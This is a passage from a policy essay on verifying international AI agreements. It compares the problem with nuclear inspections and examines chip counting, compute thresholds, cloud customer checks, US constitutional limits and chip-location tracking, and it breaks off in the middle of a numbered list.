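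Detection was easy because the victims were in hospital and laboratories could identify the poison. Penalties followed, but they were small for a government willing to take such risks, and they did not prevent the attack on Navalny.

### An "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others have suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. One version would track advanced chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) examined the idea using the Iranian, Syrian and Russian cases. He was especially interested in proposals for a single international laboratory that would do the most dangerous AI research while every other project was banned. Such a ban would require a way to detect secret projects.

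Wasil concludes that international inspectors provide valuable evidence, but that enforcing an agreement depends on the great powers, which can block penalties or withdraw. He also thinks it unrealistic to expect states to comply steadily for decades. He still sees reason to pursue an AI agreement, because it would only need to gain time for research on controlling advanced AI, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years. Governments would first have to agree that the danger is real, and he notes that AI has had no equivalent of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan in 1945.

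Events since November 2024 have supported his point about enforcement and made his account of Iran look optimistic. He could say then that the 2015 deal had not fully dissolved, but UN sanctions returned in September 2025 and the inspectors lost most of their access.

A simple calculation shows how much enforcement matters. Suppose inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations, the responsible body confirms half of those, and states impose a serious penalty in 30 per cent of the confirmed cases. A violator's chance of being punished is:

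0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 13.5 per cent

Perfect detection would raise the chance of collective punishment only to 15 per cent, while doubling the last figure would raise it to 27 per cent. These numbers are invented, but where detection is already good, better inspections do little to make collective punishment more likely.

Inspections can be useful even when the Security Council does not punish violations. States can act on the findings without a vote, as Russia's critics did in 2018. The findings can also lead to a bargain, as with North Korea, which stopped producing plutonium for eight years although the Security Council had imposed no sanctions. And inspections can show that a state is complying. While Iran kept to the 2015 limits, inspectors gave other governments evidence that it was not racing for a bomb. This might be the greatest benefit in AI, where a country may speed up its own work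 because it fears a rival's secret project. A credible report that no such project exists would remove part of the reason to speed up.

This reply is partly persuasive. Reassurance helps only governments that act on it, and the United States left the Iran deal despite favourable reports. If repeated findings lead to nothing, other states may also conclude that they can cheat with little consequence. In September 2026, AGSI's *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* examined Iranian statements about leaving the treaty, a step North Korea had already taken.

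### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a kind of enforcement that would not need a vote. Its target is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If one country rushes to build it and loses control, everyone is in danger. If the country keeps control, it may gain weapons its rivals cannot resist, possibly even a defence against their nuclear missiles. Either way, the rivals have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

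Countries could sabotage a rival's AI project by secretly spoiling the model's training, attacking the computers over a network or, in the extreme case, bombing the data centre. Each country would hold back because it knew the others could do this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and give each other some view into them.

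Attacks have sometimes worked against nuclear programmes. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later concluded was very likely a nuclear reactor. Syria never rebuilt it. The agency's Board did not find Syria in breach until June 2011, so waiting for that finding would have given Syria almost four more years to work on the site.

The main objection is that this is coercion without agreed verification. No treaty would define a forbidden project, and the country making the threat would gather the evidence, judge it and carry out the punishment. A country training a large model for commercial use would have no trusted inspector to confirm its innocence, and a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues class setting the thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which have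 no clean technical solution. Opening data centres to rivals would help, but governments would have to negotiate who may look at what, which would take them much of the way to a verification agreement.

Iran shows another risk of using force, because the attacks wrecked buildings but the uranium, which mattered most, disappeared from view. A trained AI model is far easier to move than uranium, so bombing a data centre might destroy the chips while a copy of the weights survived elsewhere. Developers who feared an attack would also have reason to scatter and hide their computers, which would make later inspection harder. Sabotage might deter a government from starting a huge, visible project, but it looks like a poor substitute for knowing what a rival has.

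### How much time AI would leave

Diplomacy was slow in all four cases. The table covers the chlorine attacks that began in 2014 for Syria and the Salisbury poisoning for Russia.

| Case | First evidence | Formal finding against the state | UN sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea | 1992 | April 1993 | October 2006 |
| Iran | August 2002 | September 2005 | December 2006 |
| Syria | April 2014 | August 2016 | None; vetoed in February 2017 |
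| Russia | March 2018 | None | None |

Slow responses to nuclear violations were survivable because making a bomb takes years. North Korea first tested one 14 years after its discrepancy came to light, and Iran has not tested one 24 years after its Natanz site was revealed. In the chemical cases the weapons already existed, so people were dying before governments had agreed on a response.

AI could resemble either, depending on what the monitors detect. A very large data centre takes a year or more to build and is hard to hide from satellites, which leaves some time for argument. Training a model inside it is much quicker. Take a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned American rule on model weights, on 100,000 H100 chips. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and developers might achieve 40 per cent of that:

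10^26 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Under the 2015 deal, Iran could delay inspectors' access to an undeclared site for up to 24 days before it was in breach. A similar clause for AI would let a developer nearly finish a training run before inspectors arrived. If somebody steals the weights of a finished model, monitors may have only hours to respond.

The real interval could be longer than these figures, because a finished model does no harm until somebody uses it, and its owner may need months to test it or to build a weapon with its help. But an outsider could not rely on that delay, or confirm afterwards that the owner had deleted every copy.

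An AI agreement would need to settle most of the argument over how to respond to a violation before one occurred. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal offers a useful model. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this clause on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Even that would be slow for AI, since 30 days is about as long as the training run at issue. A quicker rule might suspend a developer's chip deliveries and outside computing services as soon as the developer refused an inspection, and leave the question of guilt until later.

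## What could be counted in AI: chips, training runs and model weights

A rule that stops a developer's chip deliveries is useful only if somebody knows how many chips the developer already has. The older regimes all depend on things that officials can count or at least list, such as kilograms of plutonium, tonnes of phosgene, export licences and bank accounts. The fourth premise of the argument from precedent is that AI has something similar. The candidates are chips, the training runs done on them, and the weights those runs produce. Chips are fairly easy to count and training runs are harder, while it hardly makes sense to count weights.

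### Chips compared with nuclear material

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the closest study of the comparison. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy researchers. He writes that the IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hardest part of making a bomb, and because they are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

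Advanced AI chips are also hard to obtain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that in 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated the manufacture of the most advanced logic chips, with Samsung and Intel as its only rivals. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made chips with features below 14 nanometres. Baker suggests watching such factories by putting instruments on the chip-making machines, checking what the factories buy, and placing monitors at the exits.

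Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one way, because they are separate items that can carry serial numbers. A data centre should therefore be able to account for every chip, as a power reactor can for its fuel assemblies. Under Baker's scheme, inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from the declared list and ask to see those chips. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and its operator has secretly moved 1,000 of them. If the inspectors check 300, the chance that all 300 are in place is about 0.99^300, or 5 per cent. Checking 0.3 per cent of the stock would therefore give them about a 95 per cent chance of catching the operator.

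Chips outside the declared sites are a bigger problem. They give off no radiation and leave nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors look for on surfaces. Inspectors would have to look for electricity use and heat, which could also come from many other machines. Ansari found no published study of how often electricity monitoring would raise false alarms.

Inspectors also cannot tell from a chip what its owner does with it, because the same chip can train a dangerous model one day and forecast the weather the next. By contrast, they can infer a lot about uranium's purpose by measuring its enrichment, since uranium enriched to 4 per cent is reactor fuel and at 90 per cent it is bomb material.

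Companies have sold millions of AI chips that no international register records, and smugglers have taken many of them to China. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose counting these chips once, using declarations and visits, and then monitoring them. The IAEA faces the same difficulty when a state joins the safeguards system, because the state's first report may omit nuclear material, as North Korea's did in 1992.

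### How many chips a training run needs

The run of 10^26 operations that would keep 100,000 H100s busy for about 29 days needs fewer chips if the developer can wait. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with each chip again doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it needs:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000 chips

At $30,000 each, they would cost about $870 million. With cooling and other equipment they would draw around 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the same result takes 27 times less computing after three years:

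29,000 / 3^3 ≈ 1,070 chips

The chips would then cost about $32 million and draw 1.5 megawatts, no more than many factories and hospitals use.

The assumption of a threefold yearly gain comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models and found that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 5.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also reached about three, starting from the falling price of using openly released models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about four by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

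Other recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly gain at several times, and possibly ten or more, though changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Better training data may account for much of the gain. The highest figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The estimate tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and averages the results with weights that the author chose by judgement. It measures how quickly others can catch up with existing abilities, which could well be faster than progress at the frontier because latecomers can learn from published models and train on their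 answers.

The lowest figure, 2.1, comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The paper puts the total gain over about a decade at 3,360 times, but attributes a factor of 1,309 to changes that help larger runs more. Dividing the first number by the second leaves a gain of only about 2.6 times that would help small and large runs equally. If this is right, someone with a small secret cluster would benefit much less from new methods than the headline rates suggest.

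The table applies each rate to the run that needs 29,000 chips today. The last column shows when one chip could do the run in 100 days, if the rate stayed constant and chips did not improve.

| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Chips needed after three years | Years until one chip is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 times | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 3,100 | 14 |
| 3 times | *The Price of Progress* | 1,070 | 9 |
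| 6 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, upper end | 134 | 6 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, as a possibility | 29 | 4.5 |
| 60 times | MIRI | 1, for about two weeks | 2.5 |

The estimates vary so much partly because developers differ in how efficiently they use training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. That difference is too large to be explained by a month of improvement in methods.

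A rate of three times a year is still a risky basis for a rule, because most of the uncertainty lies above it. A regulator who underestimates the rate will miss the training runs that matter. At ten times a year, the 29 chips would fit into four ordinary servers. Inspectors would need to check about 9,800 chips in a stock of 100,000, instead of 300, to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 29 were missing. The IAEA has never had this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and does not shrink every year.

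### What happens to a fixed threshold

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. With the computation needed to match a given model falling threefold a year, a developer could match a model at that threshold two years later with about 10^24 operations. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and have probably passed 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, and misses smaller ones that can do what frontier models could do when lawmakers chose the number.

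The EU can change its threshold, but the Act has no formula for changing it automatically. Lowering it would burden universities and ordinary businesses, which do small training runs too. *The Closing Window* (2026) accepts that a threshold would have to fall as methods improve, and warns that controls on computing would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

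Developers can also get around a limit on training without waiting for better methods. Ansari describes a scheme in which a company trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller model below the threshold. Adapting an existing model usually takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to create it. Users can also make a model more capable by running it for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

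A developer could also get around the limit by dividing a run into parts. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which a developer could in principle present to cloud companies as 58 separate jobs of 10^22, much as a bank customer might keep each deposit below $10,000. A single cloud company would have trouble detecting this. The parts can also run in different places. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier training runs.

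How long chip counting stays useful depends on how much computing a dangerous ability initially takes. Every tenfold increase in that amount gives monitors about two more years if methods improve threefold a year, or one year if they improve tenfold. Wasil hoped that an AI agreement could gain 10, 30 or 50 years. After ten years of threefold gains, a forbidden training run that needs 59 million chips today would need only 1,000. Measured in H100s, 59 million chips is more than twice what Nvidia makes in a year. An agreement meant to last that long would probably also have to slow research on training methods, which inspectors cannot count as they count chips.

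### Why weights escape the accounts

Nuclear material accounting can detect theft because stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall in the inventory. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would show nothing missing. The copy can also be small enough to fit on a portable drive. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes.

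Monitors can still compute a digital fingerprint of the file of weights, which changes if anyone alters a single weight, and use it to confirm that the model a company submitted for testing is the one it is running. They can also try to prevent leaks. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep the weights inside a data centre, combined with close monitoring of the centre. This resembles the IAEA's seals and cameras more than its accounting of nuclear material, but it leaves less room for error, because one leak is enough and nobody can recover the copy. Once a company has published a model's weights, monitors can only watch the larger groups of chips on which people run it.

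### What inspectors could do now

Counting chips in a data centre takes no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately by sending inspectors to declared sites to count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. The table shows the ratings for some of the 20 hardware measures in Ansari's taxonomy.

| Measure | What it would do | Rating by Ansari |
| --- | --- | --- |
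| Visits to data centres | Check declared chips | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Show who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
| Electricity monitoring | Reveal heavy power use | Usable now as a rough guide |
| Register of serial numbers | Record where each chip should be | Near-term |
| Timed signals | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Counters built into chips | Add up the operations each chip performs | Needs research |
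| Proof of training | Link a finished model to a declared run | Needs research |
| Remote off-switches | Stop chips whose licence has expired | Needs research |
| Keys held by several governments | Block large runs unless all agree | Speculative |

With timed signals, a server at a known location sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because another device could then answer from somewhere else.

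Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess a country. She rates hardware inventories as low in feasibility, even though they are the simplest of the measures, because no international body has the authority to demand that data centres list their chips. She rates voluntary reporting as medium because AI companies already publish "system cards" describing their models' abilities and risks but could stop at any time.

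She gives her highest rating to a public database modelled on one inside the IAEA. The agency's system searches news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media, adds new items twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. An independent group could build a similar database about AI without anyone's permission. It would miss most of what companies and governments keep secret, but outsiders could use it to check public claims. If governments ever appointed inspectors, it would also help them decide where to look.

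### What would take years to develop

Inspectors who have counted the chips also need to know what the chips have been used for. When a developer isn't trying to hide AI training, software can distinguish it from other work fairly well by looking at how the chips use power and data connections. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested such software against a developer who is trying to disguise a training run.

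Proof of training would be more reliable. During a run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the partly trained weights and records which data came next. An inspector picks a few stretches between saved copies, repeats the calculations and checks that they give the same results. This takes far less computing than the original run. However, the two sides would need a computer they both trust, and researchers have yet to produce a version of the method that is both secure and efficient.

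Scher and Thiergart also favor limiting the connections between chips. Chips used to train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips used to answer users' questions mostly send out text. Monitors could let groups of 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but allow each group only a slow link to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Ansari is more doubtful, citing evidence that large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the data flow between sites that it once needed. Ansari also found no published figures on how slow the links would have to be.

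Most of the measures a treaty would need are also the furthest from being ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop governance features built into chips, and another four years before enough data centres have the new chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the run that takes 29,000 chips today would take 69 chips after five and a half years and 4 after eight. The new chips could still help to control the largest runs of the 2030s, but they would come too late to control today's. Equipment added to existing chips would avoid part of the delay. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version, a sealed processor that monitors the AI chip, in less than two years.

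The hardware does not have to be unbreakable. Ansari argues that a government with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protection on a few chips, but that defeating it on thousands would be too expensive. It would be enough for tampering to leave marks that an inspector could find, as it does with the IAEA's seals.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

Several nuclear specialists object to comparing AI to the bomb. Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who both work on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of an ability that anyone can use and improve. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) makes a similar point about who does the damage. An American president can launch nuclear weapons alone, and the head of an AI company may decide almost alone to release a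 model. But unlike a missile, which kills people directly, a released model does harm later, when strangers misuse it. A government cannot deter those strangers by threatening the country where the company is based.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and collected the objections to the analogy. One is that AI has uses throughout the economy, unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow military technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the analogy conceptually flawed mainly for that reason. Other objections are that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first bombs, and that software is hard to detect and changes faster than institutions do. Another, which Wasil also noted, is that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to make governments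 agree on the danger.

Together these objections seriously weaken the fourth premise. Nuclear inspectors look for a substance that has few uses and that nearly every government agrees is dangerous, whereas AI inspectors would look for forbidden uses of machines that companies everywhere use for ordinary work, and governments might not agree on what to forbid.

Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it provides concepts, warnings and bold ideas. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it because it thought the plan would make the American lead permanent, and China could object to a treaty based on American control of chips for the same reason. This is a good reason to study why nuclear talks failed, but it is not evidence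 that inspections of AI would succeed.

*Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), calls the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons troubled but says it offers useful guidance in some areas, including verification. AI and nuclear weapons have little in common when it comes to deterrence, which depends on what a weapon does and what each side believes the other would do with it. Verification depends on narrower matters, such as whether an inspector can check a declared number without learning other secrets. Chips in a large data centre are similar enough to fuel rods for experience from nuclear inspections to apply.

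Panda and McKeon also complain that people who write about AI don't distinguish carefully enough between two kinds of verification. In the first, the IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme is really civilian. In the second, rivals check each other's weapons against limits agreed in arms control treaties, sometimes with very intrusive visits and sometimes only with distant sensors. Monitoring companies' data centres for forbidden training would be like the first, while an American–Chinese cap on the size of training runs would be like the second, and the two countries could negotiate whatever methods they would both accept.

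Baker's history gives this reply some support. He studied non-proliferation inspections, American–Russian arms treaties and nuclear test bans, and found no known major failure in the strongest version of each system. In every case a weaker version came first. The IAEA began with research reactors, then covered all declared plants, and only later looked for hidden ones. He concludes that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments developed secure ways to check chips and set up a limited system early, with powers they could extend.

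Few states are known to have tried to cheat the strongest systems, and a successful cheat might still be a secret, so the record is less reassuring than it sounds. Baker also found that in three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated hidden nuclear sites (Syria, North Korea and Iran), it did so mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably need such tips even more, since a hidden room full of chips is harder to spot than a hidden reactor. Even a strong system stops helping once a government withdraws from it, as Iran did from the Additional Protocol in 2021.

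Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have always been political, and expect the same for AI. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. A national government could at least solve Krawec's problem with hardware inventories, because it can order the data centres on its territory to submit them.

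*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed in early 1963 over how many on-site inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow each year. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Underground testing continued for almost three decades. Governments could make the same compromise with AI by limiting only what happens in very large data centres. That would leave out small clusters, where developers could do more of the dangerous work as training methods improve.

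## How far monitoring of AI computing would reach into private work

A rule that covers only very large data centres affects a few companies, but extending it to small clusters could affect anybody with a powerful computer. People have proposed several designs between these extremes. The table applies the five questions about intrusiveness to four of them, starting with the least intrusive.

| Design | Whom it watches | What monitors see | What prompts a look | Who looks | What can follow |
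| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register of large data centres | Their owners | Chips and premises | A schedule or lottery | Technical inspectors | Corrections, fines |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Customers who rent many chips | Identity, payments, amount of computing | Crossing a threshold | Cloud companies, then officials | A report, loss of service |
| Chips that report their location | Owners of exported chips | Where each chip is | A routine signal | Chip companies, then officials | An export investigation |
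| Limits on small clusters and research | Owners of more than 16 top chips, AI researchers | Code, training data, people's work | A medium-sized training run, or a tip | Foreign and domestic inspectors, intelligence agencies | Severe penalties, sanctions, military attack |

### A register of data centres

In the lightest design, owners declare their chips and inspectors check the declaration, as in the first step of nuclear safeguards. The most detailed version appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. The register of chips is the treaty's mildest part. Each government would have 120 days to list its clusters of AI chips, with their location, type, number, serial numbers and connections. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks'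 notice before anyone moved chips.

Counting chips does not reveal what anyone computes with them. An inspector can do it without opening any files, even if many customers share the data centre. The secrets at risk are mostly commercial and military, because the size of a cluster gives rivals a good idea of what its owner can train. For sensitive sites, the draft allows inspections to rely more on automatic checks and give foreign inspectors less access.

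American officials already spend far more time on private premises in other industries. According to the draft's commentary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and meat companies may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site.

The number of businesses affected depends on how large a cluster must be before its owner has to register it. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find ones with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. If registration started at 10,000 chips, governments could therefore rely largely on satellites and electricity records to find unregistered clusters. The draft starts at 16, so governments would also need sales records, interviews with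 technicians and police investigations.

### What a cloud company already sees

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which in 2023 had no legal duty in the United States to verify their customers' identities. Egan and Heim proposed that these companies check the identity of anyone who uses more than a set amount of computing, keep records, and report customers who match high-risk profiles set by the government. Officials could then have the company cut off a customer. Egan and Heim also wanted to make sure that every customer is a real legal entity, in case an AI program tries to rent computing power for itself.

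Egan and Heim argued that this would cost customers no privacy, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can convert hours into operations. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days, or 1.44 million chip-hours, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

1,440,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

The bill shows that the customer could have trained a fairly large model, but not that it did. The table shows what else a cloud company can see.

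| Information | Can the cloud company see it? |
| --- | --- |
| Name, address, payment details | Yes |
| Internet addresses and times of use | Yes |
| Number of chips and hours | Yes |
| Power use and traffic between chips | Yes, and they often reveal the type of work |
| Program code, training data, model weights | Not if the customer protects them |
| Users' prompts and the model's answers | Not if the customer protects them, though whoever runs the model for users usually can |

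Lu describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google have deliberately limited what they can see of their customers' data. They encrypt stored data and let customers keep the keys. They also sell "confidential computing", which processes data in a protected part of the hardware that the cloud company's own staff cannot read. The companies could report the first few rows of the table from records they already keep, but to report the last two they might have to rebuild their systems and break promises to customers.

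In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that came close to this boundary. It would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any they knew were training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, email and internet addresses, and phone number. But the department counted even misinformation as malicious activity, and Lu points out that it did not explain how anyone would judge what a model could do. A company cannot tell from a bill for chip-hours whether a model can write malware, so a cautious one might have felt pressed to inspect its customers' work.

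The training reports were based on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an order from his first term, which the revocation did not affect, but Lu still described the rule as a draft in late 2025. Morrison Foerster notes that the separate remote-access rule of November 2026 counts the combined computing of linked data centres and also applies when a data centre changes its use after the chips arrive. The remote-access rule does not require operators to read anyone's data.

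Unlike bank checks, a monitoring scheme with a high computing threshold would leave out nearly everyone. Officials could examine each report, which would avoid most of the trouble banks have with false alarms. A determined customer could still evade the scheme by splitting a large job between several companies or renting through a shell company. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether companies may tell customers about reports, which banks may not do.

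### What American courts might allow

Lu's main conclusion is that the US Constitution probably lets the government demand figures about computing but not the contents of encrypted files. Some steps in the argument are much stronger than others.

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the state, so a company may look through its customers' data for its own reasons. But if it searches mainly to help the government, courts treat it as the government's agent. The closest cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but does not require them to search. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned users' files, because it had chosen to do so. Lu thinks the 2024 draft rule would also have passed this test, because it covered only training that the company already knew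 about. A duty to inspect customers' work would probably fail, since cloud companies do not do this now and have promised not to.

The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, a customer probably has none in billing records or chip-hours, just as callers have none in the phone numbers they dial. Lu argues that encrypted files are different because the customer has, in effect, locked them in a box. *Carpenter* and *Riley v. California* (2014) give this some support. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest.

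The law professor Orin Kerr disagrees, comparing encryption to writing in a foreign language, which has never stopped the police from translating a letter they lawfully hold. Lower courts are split on whether people give up their privacy when they accept a company's terms of service. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that an internet provider's right to open emails did not end its customers' expectation of privacy, but a federal court held in 2020 that a Microsoft user had agreed to scanning by accepting the company's terms. Appeals courts also disagree on whether officials may open a file that software has flagged but no employee has looked at, which would matter if cloud companies flagged training runs automatically.

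Lu does not discuss administrative searches, the largest gap in the argument. Even if inspecting a training run counts as a search, the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. Under *Camara* and *Barlow's*, Congress could let judges issue warrants to inspect large training runs even when no one suspects the particular developer of a violation. Those warrants would be easiest to defend if inspectors looked only for breaches of AI rules and prosecutors could not use anything else the inspectors found.

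The First Amendment argument is about speech that the government compels. Courts usually let the government make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if disclosure is not too burdensome. Chip-hours fit that description, but a company's opinion on whether a model might be dangerous fits it less well. Lu goes further, arguing that making a cloud company write software to decrypt its customers' files would force it to express a view of privacy that it rejects. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, after a judge ordered it to help the FBI get into a gunman's iPhone. The courts never settled the question because the FBI found another way to unlock the phone.

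The First Amendment argument seems weaker than the Fourth Amendment one. A decryption tool is used to unlock data, and few people would read it as a statement. *Bernstein*, the best-known authority for treating code as speech, is a withdrawn opinion about a mathematician who wanted to publish his ideas. Since 1994, federal law has required phone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen in, though it does not make them decrypt messages when only the customer has the key.

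### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would apply to advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to check where the chips are, through inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement, and a single method chosen by the department would satisfy it.

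The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the bill was likely to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill. Negotiators were still discussing it in mid-November, and a final text was due in December.

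Supporters of tracking AI chips point to the scale of smuggling. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says developers have already demonstrated timed location signals on H100s. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the government could approve more exports if it knew where the chips went, and that the signals protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance".

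The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that staff from Nvidia, a member of the group, had privately told him they could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. If he is right, cost and customers' objections are probably bigger obstacles than engineering.

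The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location functions would also make the chips less secure. How serious this is depends on the design. A hacker could switch off a whole data centre if its chips obeyed remote shutdown orders, but would find little to exploit in chips that only answer a timed request. Rehman, who has no legal background, criticises the bill's "periodic" inspections because a smuggler who knew the date could prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors make some of their visits without notice for this reason.

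The privacy claim is fair for timed signals, which show roughly what country a chip is in and nothing about its work. The bill also covers only chips that leave the United States. But a manufacturer might put the same function in every chip to avoid making two versions, as software companies once sold weak encryption to everybody. If the function spread to laptops or gaming computers, a log of chip locations would show where people live and travel. A law could prevent much of this by limiting the requirement to data-centre chips and specifying who may keep the records and for how long.

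Congress is also considering the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report smuggling, without adding any monitoring equipment. The Senate passed it in May 2026, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Informants exposed Toshiba Machine's sales to the Soviet Union and helped expose the Khan network, so rewarding them may do as much as tracking to catch large schemes.

### Proving a fact without opening the files

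Lu hopes that new technology could let regulators check what they need without reading anyone's data. Proof of training, in which an inspector repeats a few stretches of a run, could work this way. To confirm that a run stayed below a legal limit, for example, the two sides could proceed as follows:

1. During training, the developer sends the regulator only digital fingerprints of the saved weights, the code and the next batch of data. It mixes in a secret random number so that nobody can guess the contents.
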